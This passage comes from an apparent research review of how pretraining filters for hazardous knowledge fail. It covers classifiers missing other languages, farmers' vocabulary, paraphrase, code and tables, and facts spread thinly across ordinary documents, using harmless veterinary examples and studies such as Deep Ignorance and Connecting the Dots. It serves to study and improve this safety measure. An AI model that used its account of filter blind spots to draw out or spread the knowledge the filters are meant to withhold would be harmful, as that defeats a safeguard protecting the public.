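Even if knowledge learned in one language doesn't carry over to another, users may still get it by asking in the language the classifier missed. A model that has read enough Portuguese text about horse diseases may answer questions about them in Portuguese even if it fails the same questions in English. A developer who tests a filtered model only in English could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks this knowledge.

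In the worked example with 400 documents per fact, the 20 missed Portuguese copies were enough to teach a model each fact in Portuguese. But if each copy is worth 5.9% of an English one, which is one of the measured ratios, the 20 copies equal only about 1.2 English exposures, far too few for the model to learn the fact in English.

In an English corpus, even the most common foreign language may supply too few copies for this to happen. In T5's training data, that language made up 0.05% of the total. If subjects were equally common in every language, a fact with 10,000 English documents would have about five in that language. The English-only classifier in *Deep Ignorance* therefore probably did little harm to that experiment, whose main corpus was English. Using the same classifier would be much riskier on a corpus with 5% Portuguese, where the same fact would have about 500 Portuguese documents.

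Some subjects, however, are much more common in one language than in others. Oji and colleagues compared globally known subjects with subjects tied to Iran and the Persian-speaking world. The second group had a median of 284 mentions in the English corpus but about 40,000 in the Persian one, although the English corpus was three times as large. An English filter would miss nearly all the text about such subjects. It can therefore miss a whole subfield, such as the diseases of a regional breed of sheep, as well as a small share of every subfield.

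Missed text in several languages can also add up. Suppose a classifier misses five documents about a fact in each of 50 languages. If each foreign exposure is worth 0.9% of an English one, the 250 documents are worth about two English exposures. At 5.9%, they are worth about 15, enough to pass the threshold of ten. This calculation assumes that every language transfers equally well and that the effects add up. The bilingual experiments tested neither assumption, but the calculation suggests that many small blind spots could matter more as transfer improves.

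### Dialect and over-removal

A filter that removes other languages can also make the opposite error, mistaking non-standard English for a foreign language and deleting text that the developer meant to keep. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked 200 lines that their classifier had labelled non-English from each corpus they studied. In Stories, a collection of narrative web text, 55 of these lines were English. In BookCorpus, a collection of books, 26 were, including a line of dialogue that imitated a dialect. The misclassified lines tended to be short and were often in non-standard English.

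The language classifier had labelled less than 1% of each corpus as non-English, so these errors would remove little text overall, but they would mostly affect dialogue and speakers whose English differs from the standard. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Lucy and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language filters can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of English. They also cite Dodge and colleagues, who in 2021 linked C4's filtering to a loss of words for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

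Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on English web pages that mentioned people, comparing removal rates by gender and origin but not by dialect. A blocklist of offensive words removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A filter that kept text resembling popular web pages removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. Which group loses more text therefore depends on the kind of filter, so a developer cannot assume that a subject filter will treat dialect as a language filter does. A veterinary filter might wrongly remove a farmer's harmless post, or miss a relevant one because the farmer uses a local name for a disease.

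### Dropping unsupported languages

The simplest way to handle languages that a filter can't read is to remove them from the training data. This should work fairly well against individual facts. If a language classifier caught 99% of the Portuguese documents in a corpus, a fact that appeared in 500 of them would remain in only five. The number could be higher if the classifier's misses were concentrated in certain kinds of document. It would be much harder to keep the model from learning any Portuguese at all.

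Dropping text in other languages only modestly harms a model meant for English speakers. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, models trained on English and a second language predicted English only slightly better than models trained on the English half alone. The developer would still lose some non-standard English and some harmless mixed-language text. For a multilingual model, dropping a language removes far more harmless knowledge than hazardous knowledge and makes the model less useful to everyone who speaks that language.

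The balance also depends on the size of the language. A widely used language can supply enough copies of each fact to teach a model the target domain, so it is worth building a classifier for it or translating its documents before classifying them. A small language usually supplies few copies, and its speakers may have few other models to choose from, so the case for dropping it is weak unless much of the text on some part of the target domain is in that language. Developers may still be tempted to drop small languages first because they have the fewest labelled examples. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages partly because the number of documents falls quickly beyond that, although their source collection covers thousands of languages.

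## Code, specialist vocabulary and paraphrase

A classifier can also miss text in the language it was built for. One that learned about animal diseases from English research papers may not recognize the subject in English lectures, forum posts, spreadsheets or computer programs, which may use different terms, word the same facts differently, or present them in code or tables.

Nobody in these cases is trying to fool a filter. A programmer picks a short variable name for convenience, and a farmer uses the local name for a disease. Studies that reword text until a detector misses it test deliberate disguise, so they are a poor guide to how often a filter misses ordinary documents.

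### The training mix in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem, and named lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions as other places where the same knowledge could appear. Their rewrites therefore covered every target-domain paper, once in each of three forms, and a sample of the general biology papers. With the labelled web pages, the classifier's training set looked like this:

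| Kind of document | Target domain | Other | Share in target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, mostly papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten as articles, lectures or exams | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

Because most of the rewritten documents belonged to the target domain, the classifier could have learned to treat the style of a lecture or an exam as a warning sign. It would then remove harmless biology lectures rather than miss hazardous ones. It could also have learned from the web pages to treat their style as a sign that a document is harmless. The forms that worried the team are therefore probably not its worst blind spots. Forum threads, manuals, spreadsheets and programs seem more likely to be, since they look more like the web pages or unlike anything in the training set.

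The rewrites also vary less than their names suggest. The article and lecture prompts asked for graduate-level text that kept all technical terminology, numbers and statistical findings. The exam prompt asked for questions about technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. No prompt asked for anything like a newspaper story, which would replace most of the technical terms with everyday words.

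The blocklist's measured recall was 98% on the papers and their rewrites. But a rewrite that keeps every technical term also keeps every listed term, so the test could hardly show what happens when the vocabulary changes. The team kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier could not do well on a test document just by having seen another version of it. But the test covered new papers only in forms the classifier had already seen in training.

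### Jargon and plain words

The blocklist terms were extracted using a prompt for words that would be "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature". This restriction keeps the filter from flagging much of the web, but it also leaves out the words that a journalist, a patient or a farmer would use. A random sample of the finished list includes a brand of laboratory staining kit and "kc207813", which looks like a database record number and may appear in only a handful of papers.

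Many animal diseases have one name in veterinary papers and another among farmers. Parturient hypocalcaemia is milk fever, ruminal tympany is bloat, and hypomagnesaemic tetany is grass staggers. A blocklist made from papers would probably include the technical names but omit the farmers' names, especially "bloat", which has several other meanings.

Short documents are at a further disadvantage because the *Deep Ignorance* filter only examines documents with at least two listed terms. The following invented example assumes that each technical term in a document has the same chance of being on the list, independently of the others:

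| Document | Technical terms | Chance that each is listed | Chance that fewer than two are listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 40 | 20% | 0.15% |
| Forum post by a vet | 5 | 20% | 74% |
| Forum post by a farmer | 5 | 5% | 98% |

The vet uses the same vocabulary as the researcher, but the blocklist still misses most of the vet's posts because they are short. Plain words make less difference here.

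The harm from these misses depends on what the posts contain. Plain-language text tends to cover elementary facts, which a model may learn anyway from general biology text that the filter correctly keeps. Measured values and laboratory methods mostly appear alongside technical terms that a blocklist can catch. Practical know-how is an exception, because experienced farmers on a forum may describe how to handle a difficult calving in more useful detail than any paper does, using words that no blocklist contains.

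Jargon also causes false positives. O'Brien and colleagues told Llama to leave out terms that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus", but the list still included "coronaviruses". When Llama labelled web pages for the classifier, its instructions were to count borderline pages as target domain and to favour that label for technical text about COVID. These instructions may have helped teach the classifier to associate pandemic vocabulary with the target domain, an association that led it to remove a news story about oil prices.

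The test for whether a term was specific enough also left out how often the term appeared on the web. It only compared the term's frequency in target-domain papers with its frequency in general biology papers. A veterinary blocklist checked only against other medical papers might keep "ram" and "crop" (a pouch in a bird's throat), although most web pages containing these words are about something else. Llama's second pass, which also rejected terms common in general text, should have caught many such terms.

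A classifier trained on web prose has a different weakness, because its training data would contain few examples of older, rarer or newly coined terms. A developer without expert-selected papers might train such a classifier on web pages labeled by a large model, and it would learn the words most common on the web today.

The name for the same thing can change several times within a subject. Older books call one chronic lung disease of horses "broken wind" or "heaves". Vets later called it recurrent airway obstruction, and many now call it equine asthma. A classifier trained on recent web pages might not recognize a Victorian handbook's chapter on broken wind. The newest name is easier to recognize because both of its words are familiar, but a drug's brand name or a gene's abbreviation has no familiar words to help.

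The encoder underneath the classifier partly makes up for this. It was trained on far more text than the labelled examples contain, so it may represent "heaves" much like "asthma" even if no labelled document uses the word. It cannot do this for words that appeared after its training. ModernBERT, for example, was finished in 2024, so its training data contains no terms coined in 2026.

O'Brien and colleagues found that ModernBERT outperformed SciBERT, an encoder trained on scientific papers, on a test set made up largely of papers and rewritten papers. They think the likely reason is that ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at once, far more than the older encoders. If so, processing more of each document mattered more than a specialized vocabulary, at least on this test set.

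Published tests of pretraining filters do not seem to break down recall by the age or rarity of a document's terms, so the size of this blind spot is unknown. Very rare terms may matter little, because the model rarely encounters them in training.

### Paraphrase

A document can keep the technical terms and change everything around them, or it can change nearly all the words. "The normal body temperature of a horse is about 38 °C" and "Expect a healthy mare to read 38 on the thermometer" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words. A classifier has to recognize both from the features it learned.

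The best evidence on paraphrase comes from benchmark decontamination, in which developers remove test questions from training data so that a model cannot score well by memorizing them. They usually look for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a test question. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

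Developers still rely on this method. *FLUX* (2026) reports that n-gram matching found 243 contaminated documents among about 62 million, and describes the remaining data as contamination-free, which can only mean free of exact and near-exact copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used a similar method and also found little contamination, but warns that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) gives the same warning about translations.

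Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured what these methods miss. They had a language model reword MMLU questions and mixed 100 pairs of original and reworded questions with 100 random pairs. Searching for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded questions. Their procedure partly guaranteed this result, because it kept rewording a question until a detector such as n-gram matching missed it.

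Their tests of embeddings tell us more about classifiers. Here an embedding represents a whole text instead of a single token, and a detector flags two texts whose embeddings are similar enough. The table gives the F1 scores on reworded English questions:

| Method | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
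| Multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 as judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

With 100 reworded pairs in the test, an F1 of 0.111 means the multilingual encoder recognized at most 11 of them. It used the same threshold for history as for sociology, where it was nearly perfect. Yang and colleagues explain that questions resemble one another more in some subjects than in others. A similarity threshold of 0.8 might work well for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. A pretraining filter also applies one threshold to every subfield, so its recall could vary in the same way.

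Yang and colleagues also searched real datasets, where nobody had reworded anything to avoid detection. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the most similar training text and asked GPT-4 whether that text was a rewording of the question.

| Training data | Test | Questions with a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
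| MATH training set | MATH test set | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| FLAN (reasoning portion) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises, and many programmers have written solutions to similar ones. The MMLU cases include a question about which meat goes in a Reuben sandwich, and the FLAN text contains a description of the sandwich followed by the same question. These counts depend on GPT-4's judgement, but they show that ordinary rewording is common for some kinds of knowledge and rare for others.

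A later study, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), searched more text and used a broader definition. It looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model to solve a test question even if they share none of its wording. The search covered about 260 GB of the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, including all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. It found at least one duplicate for every exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competition site whose problems are harder.

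Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures probably understate how well the methods work, because the Olmo team had already run its own decontamination, which may have removed the easiest cases. The methods were also designed to find copies of a question, not other questions that teach the same solution.

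On pairs that people had also labelled, the language model that judged the duplicates identified at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and exact copies. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher than the model's count.

Filtering by subject is easier than decontamination because the filter only needs to recognize what a document is about. A paraphrase that leaves no ten-word sequence intact may still contain several listed terms, and a document usually contains more evidence of its subject than a single sentence does. Decontamination results therefore overstate how much paraphrase weakens a subject filter. The closest comparison is the results for embeddings, where the damage from paraphrase ranged from slight to nearly total, depending on the encoder and the subject.

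Models learn from text that these methods miss. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller of two Llama 2 models on reworded MMLU questions, and its score on the originals rose from 45.3% to 88.5%. This took 16 passes over the questions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single missed document. Spiesberger and colleagues compared training on exact copies of problems from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, with training on new versions of the same problems. A model that scored 66% beforehand reached 88% after training on the exact copies and 86–88% after training on the new versions. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score.

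### Code across programming languages

Code can express the same idea in very different ways. A programmer who rewrites a Python function in C keeps the algorithm but changes most of the text. When Yang and colleagues tested detectors on rewritten HumanEval solutions, the F1 scores were as follows, where guessing at random would score 0.5:

| Method | Reworded Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
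| Matching runs of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama, a code model | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from a general text encoder | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 as judge | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The code model did worse than the text encoder, although the two used different thresholds and the code model might have done better with another one. An encoder trained on code may not solve the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried two methods made for comparing code, and each removed only about 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

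What a model learns in one programming language carries over to others quite well. Yang and colleagues trained CodeLlama on HumanEval solutions in different languages and tested it in Python:

| Training text | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Reworded Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| C only | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java | 59.8% | 67.1% |

The C solutions produced 37% as much gain as Python in the smaller model and 27% as much in the larger one. All five languages together produced 77% and 69% as much. In another experiment, small models trained on invented facts learned only a few per cent as much from an exposure in a foreign language as from one in their own. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but a blind spot for one programming language looks more harmful than a blind spot of the same size for a distant natural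 language.

### Identifiers, tables and data files

Code can also contain facts about other subjects. A program that monitors a stable might include this line:

`if temp_c > 38.5: alert(mare_id)`

The program implies that 38.5 °C is a high temperature for a horse, but the only sign that it concerns horses is "mare" in a variable name. A classifier trained on prose will have had few such examples in its training data. Comments may provide some ordinary sentences, but many programs have few comments.

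A table's meaning depends on how its rows and columns line up. A data file may name its columns once and then list thousands of rows of codes and numbers. When the *Deep Ignorance* classifier scores such a file in chunks, a chunk from the middle contains no column names, although the first chunk might still reveal the subject.

A file that is meaningless on its own also teaches the language model little. The model can learn a horse's normal temperature from a table only if something connects the number to horses. The danger is files that the language model can interpret but the classifier cannot. There are probably many of these, since the classifier is much smaller and learned the subject mostly from prose, whereas many language models train on large amounts of code.

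The text a classifier reads also depends on the extractor, the program that turns web pages into plain text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same web pages and passed each version through the same pipeline, which removes duplicates and keeps the pages that a classifier rates as high quality. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. The differences were sometimes systematic. On 7.6% of the websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 80% of those pages.

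These figures show that formatting alone can change a classifier's decision about a page, but they don't transfer directly to a subject filter. Li and colleagues kept only about the top tenth of pages by quality, so a small change in formatting could move many pages across the threshold, whereas a page about horse diseases should remain recognizable in most versions.

The extractors differed most on tables. One generally deleted them, one sometimes lost the contents of cells, and one kept the contents but sometimes ran columns together. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on data that included pages with tables, then asked them questions about tables from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 11.9% with the extractor that kept the contents, 3.7% with the one that lost some cells, and 1.6% with the one that deleted tables.

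If an extractor deletes tables, they reach neither the classifier nor the language model, so the deletion creates no blind spot. Keeping tables makes the model more capable and adds to the content the filter must classify. Li and colleagues recommend combining the output of several extractors, which increased usable text by up to 71%. A developer who does this should check that a filter tuned on one extractor's text also works on text from the others.

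### Tests of classifiers on software text

Few published tests measure how well subject filters handle code, but tests of related tasks give some idea. *JevVibe* (2026) tested three language models on naming the security flaw in a piece of code, choosing from 50 kinds. The strongest models had similar overall accuracy but differed widely on several kinds of flaw. Their ranking also changed between programming languages, although the mixture of flaws differed between languages too. Naming a flaw is harder than recognizing a subject, but this is another case where models with similar average accuracy had different weaknesses.

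Other studies look for toxic comments among software developers, whose vocabulary differs from that of social media users. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) ran ToxiCR, a detector built for developers' comments, on 101.5 million comments from GitHub. It flagged about 756,000 (0.74%). Two people labelled a random sample of 600 flagged comments and judged 532 toxic, a precision of about 89%.

This check followed earlier advice to retest such tools before using them in a new setting, but it could not measure recall because it covered only flagged comments. At that precision, about 670,000 of the flagged comments were toxic. Recall would be 87% if 0.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic and 40% if 1% were, and the sample of 600 would look the same in both cases.

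A later tool can then inherit this gap. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026) describes a system that sorts toxic comments into 11 types. Its developers used 600 labelled comments, 532 of them toxic. This is apparently the same sample, so it would lack any kind of toxicity that ToxiCR never flags. Even on these comments, the system often mislabelled toxicity aimed at an object, such as a piece of software, and sometimes labelled it non-toxic.

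### StackExchange and the obfuscation question

The strong filter and the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* differed most on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming. The two filters removed mostly the same scientific papers and web pages, but the classifier kept a large share of the StackExchange posts that the blocklist had flagged.

This could mean that the blocklist flagged those posts by mistake and the classifier corrected the error. O'Brien and colleagues favor this explanation, since most of the removed StackExchange documents they looked at seemed to be false positives. But the classifier could also have kept some target-domain posts because they looked like the harmless web pages in its training set. The rate of disagreement can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone would have to read a sample of the posts the classifier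 kept.

O'Brien and colleagues instead print two randomly chosen posts that the two-stage filter removed. One is a question about what a "doublet" (two or more cells mistakenly recorded as one) is in single-cell sequencing, a standard method in biology. The other has nothing to do with biology. It is a question about how to obfuscate software written for Microsoft's .NET platform, which makes a finished program hard for competitors to take apart.

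The obfuscation question must have contained at least two listed terms and scored above the classifier's threshold. The paper does not mark the terms or explain the score. A laboratory abbreviation may also name something in computing, which would explain the blocklist's mistake. The classifier's mistake is more surprising because its training data included cybersecurity documents as examples of text to keep.

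The low threshold offers a partial explanation. Any document that scores above 0.01 is removed, so even slight uncertainty about whether it is harmless is enough. If unfamiliar text such as code tends to get uncertain scores, a low threshold will produce false positives, while a threshold of 0.5 would produce misses. The same weakness could therefore cause one pipeline to delete harmless programming questions and another to let through hazardous data files.

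### Where linked facts gather

Tables and data files hold the most linked facts in one place. A page listing the normal temperature, pulse and breathing rate of 20 species contains 60 facts, and a filter that misses the page misses all of them. Files in the same collection often follow the same conventions, so the filter is likely to miss the others too. However, each file may state a fact only once, and developers usually remove duplicates. As with the missed handbook, a model is unlikely to learn much from a missed table unless other missed documents repeat its contents.

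Specialist vocabulary is more dangerous because the documents it causes a classifier to miss contain linked facts. A new or isolated subfield tends to have its own terms, and nearly every document in it uses them. A classifier that doesn't recognize the terms can miss the papers, lectures and discussions together, so the model trains repeatedly on the same facts. This is close to the worked example in which the filter misses all of poultry and nothing else. A very new subfield is less of a concern at first because few people have written about it, but the amount of text grows while the classifier stays the same.

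When a blocklist misses plain-language text, the effect is more like missing a foreign language. Farmers and journalists write about every part of veterinary medicine in everyday words, so a blocklist without those words lets through a small share of the text on many facts. Whether the model learns a given fact depends mostly on how common that fact is. The model can use these facts in English directly, whereas it would first have to translate facts learned from foreign-language text.

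Misses caused by paraphrase are the least concentrated on particular facts, because people reword whatever they write about. These misses usually have about the same effect as random ones, and they matter most for facts that many people have restated. Basic programming is an extreme case. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. At that rate, a million examples would contain about 400 duplicates of each exercise, and all the decontamination methods together would remove about two of them.

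These blind spots can overlap. The data files of a new subfield are likely to use its abbreviations as column names, and its practitioners may discuss the files in short forum posts. A filter trained without this vocabulary could then wrongly discard the table, the program that processes it and the thread that explains both, which together would have shown the model the same facts in several forms.

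## Hazardous knowledge spread thinly over ordinary documents

A filter can label every document correctly and still let the model learn the target subject. In the blind spots described so far, the filter misses a document that belongs to the target domain, and a better classifier would catch it. But a filter for veterinary medicine should keep a novel with one paragraph about a difficult foaling. If hundreds of novels, memoirs and news stories contain such paragraphs, the model is trained on a good deal of text about foaling.

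### The document as the wrong unit

Developers usually measure recall by counting documents. In the worked example, a model needs ten exposures to learn a fact. If 100 veterinary documents state the fact and 12 documents on other subjects mention it in passing, a perfect classifier removes the 100 and keeps the 12. Its recall is 100%, but the 12 remaining documents are enough for the model to learn the fact. More labelled examples or a larger classifier would not help, because the classifier already labels every document correctly.

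Knowledge can be spread thinly in two ways. An embedded passage is a stretch of target-domain text inside a longer document about something else, like the foaling in the novel. Scattered evidence is a set of facts that are harmless individually and amount to target-domain knowledge only when combined. For example, one page might say that the liver uses a certain enzyme to break down a common painkiller, and another that cats have very little of that enzyme. Together they imply that the painkiller is poisonous to cats, although neither page mentions poisoning.

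A filter can deal with embedded passages by scoring smaller pieces of text. If it has to keep or remove whole documents, catching these passages also removes a lot of harmless text. Removing a 2,000-word article because of a 40-word passage discards 49 harmless words for every word from the target domain. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* loses some harmless text this way, since it scores long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores high. That should catch a veterinary chapter in a long book, but a sentence or two may barely change a chunk's score.

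Smaller pieces don't help with scattered evidence. The page about the enzyme belongs to general biology however finely a filter divides it.

### Biology in the rest of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to remove neighbouring subjects as well as the target domain. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens), with biology as the target domain. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article only to its highest-scoring topic, so an article on malaria could count as medicine no matter how much it contains about mosquitoes. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

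A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology. Every model took the same number of training steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining articles.

The researchers reported the results as a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an unfiltered model could skip and still predict text as well as the filtered one. A 95% penalty means that 5% of the computation would be enough, a 20-fold slowdown for the filtered model.

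| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because more of their training was on those topics.

The neighbouring articles do not seem to have taught the model much biology, since the strict filter made it only a little worse at biology than the weak one did. The slowdown rose from about 20 to about 25, while the strict filter severely damaged medicine, chemistry and environment. The difference was also small in fine-tuning. The weakly filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered model after 92 million.

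One possible reason is that most of Wikipedia's biology is in biology articles. Another is that the rest is in articles on subjects such as farming, food and the lives of naturalists. Both filters kept these, so comparing the two filters can't show how much biology the articles contain.

Results from selective gradient masking, which confines the target domain to a region of the network that the developer later deletes, hint that the strictly filtered model learned some biology from the articles left in its training data. The masked model trained on every article and still had the highest penalty on biology, 99%, with only 38% on the neighbouring topics. But deleting part of a network can also make it worse at biology text for other reasons. In one comparison, the masked model's error at first fell faster during fine-tuning than the weakly filtered model's, and the researchers suspect that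 the masked model had lost some of its biology only superficially.

Two filtered models could also differ noticeably in the biological facts they know but only slightly in how well they predict biology articles, because a model can predict such articles fairly well by being good at English. Under the researchers' scaling rule, 5% of the computation would train an unfiltered model with about 57 million parameters on some 42 million tokens of biology articles. The weakly filtered model predicted biology as well as this smaller model would, without reading any article that the classifier had labelled biology. It probably knew fewer biological facts than the smaller model and made up for them with better English and more general knowledge.

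Shilov and colleagues point out that a hazardous subject would also be rarer than biology. Wikipedia's editors try to give each subject its own article, but ordinary web pages follow no such rule, so the share of hazardous material found in documents about other subjects could be larger or smaller on those pages than in Wikipedia.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

One web page that Rathi and Radford used to build their medical filter praises a hydroponic garden and mentions that its sterile growing environment protects the vegetables from *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove just a few words.

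To build such a filter, Rathi and Radford first needed a label for every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many tied to a recognizable topic. They selected 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one. This extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much computation, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to predict its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

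They then filtered the flagged tokens in two ways:

- With loss masking, the language model still reads a medical token, but training does not teach it to predict that token.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never reads it.

Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around a medical one, but the model may still learn something about medical words from having them in its input. Removing those words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

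Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the largest model, removing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents.

The document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own, with an F1 of 0.941 on test documents compared with 0.894 on test tokens. But a document classifier can be right about nearly every page and still leave all the medical words on pages about other topics in the training data. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of unit can matter more than classifier accuracy.

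The size of the gap is less certain. Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown on medical articles from which they had removed unrelated tokens, using the same features that had supplied the training labels, so the test concentrated on the kind of words the token filter targets. They also acknowledge that prediction error favours loss masking, which acts directly on the model's ability to predict those words. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to be an extrapolation. If training data grew in proportion to model size, so that computation grew with the square of model size, the smallest unfiltered model used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation, which is well below that range.

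Token filtering also worked better than document filtering on other tests, by smaller margins. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but on questions from the US medical licensing exam, the token-filtered models scored below the document-filtered one. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions, and one filtered model wrongly answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering lowered correctness at least tenfold, more than document filtering did.

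Fine-tuning gives perhaps the most useful comparison, since it shows how much a model still has to learn. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model needed almost nine times as much medical text after token removal as after document filtering, and twice as much after loss masking.

Token filtering also did less damage to nearby subjects than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford varied the filtering thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, the token-filtered models were better at biology.

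GPT-2 learned some basic French from passages embedded in English documents, which Rathi and Radford give as a reason for filtering tokens. In one training document, an English speaker admits that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not a fool. A language classifier should label that document English.

However, a model can learn French, like the Spanish in the children's stories, from scattered passages more easily than it can learn separate facts. A novelist is likely to mention that a foal stands soon after birth, as many other authors do, but unlikely to give the dose of a sedative. Embedded passages therefore probably teach a model the basics of a subject better than the specialized parts.

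Even a perfectly accurate token classifier would miss some of the text that makes a model better at medicine, all of which the developer wants to remove. The classifier detects medical knowledge, but Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a capability without containing any knowledge of the subject. Scattered evidence is one example.

### Inferring a hidden fact from many documents

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could work out censored knowledge from hints spread across many training documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave one clue to a harmless puzzle. They then asked the models for the hidden fact without supplying the documents or letting the models write out their reasoning.

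In one puzzle, the documents gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a hidden one with a code name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single clue gave the answer away. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 clues for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, it was right 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to respond to questions about the city. For example, when asked what people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong options, it assigned the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

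Models also inferred simple arithmetic functions from examples that each gave one input and its output. After enough examples, GPT-3.5 could write the definitions of functions such as *x* + 14 and *x* + 883, the second of which it had probably not seen often before. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one inferred function after another.

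A third puzzle used biased coins, with one flip per example. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely named the bias with much certainty, but in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on. The models must have pooled evidence from many examples.

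Putting up to 200 of the clues in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse than fine-tuning. This suggests that the model had drawn its conclusions during training and wasn't recalling individual clues when it answered. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four kinds of puzzle used to test both, although the two models may differ in more than size.

These results show that a model can learn a fact even when every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data. They are much weaker evidence that a model could recover a whole subject that had been filtered out. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to connect a new name to the city. A model trained on nothing about poultry diseases would have no such knowledge to connect the clues to. The function *x* + 883 is a better analogy because the model had to construct it, but its parts were familiar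 and its structure was very simple.

The evidence was also unrealistically plentiful and pure. Each hidden city had thousands of clues in nearly the same form, and the training set contained nothing else. In a web corpus, the clues to a hazardous fact would be few, varied and mixed with irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences a real hazard would require. They added that the variety of pretraining data might help a model make such inferences, but they did not test this.

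### Combining two facts

Connecting the cat and the painkiller requires another kind of inference, called two-hop reasoning, in which a model links two facts through something they share. To name the birthplace of Russ's wife, a model must retrieve whom Russ married and then where she was born. It can do this internally and output only the answer, or it can write the wife's name first.

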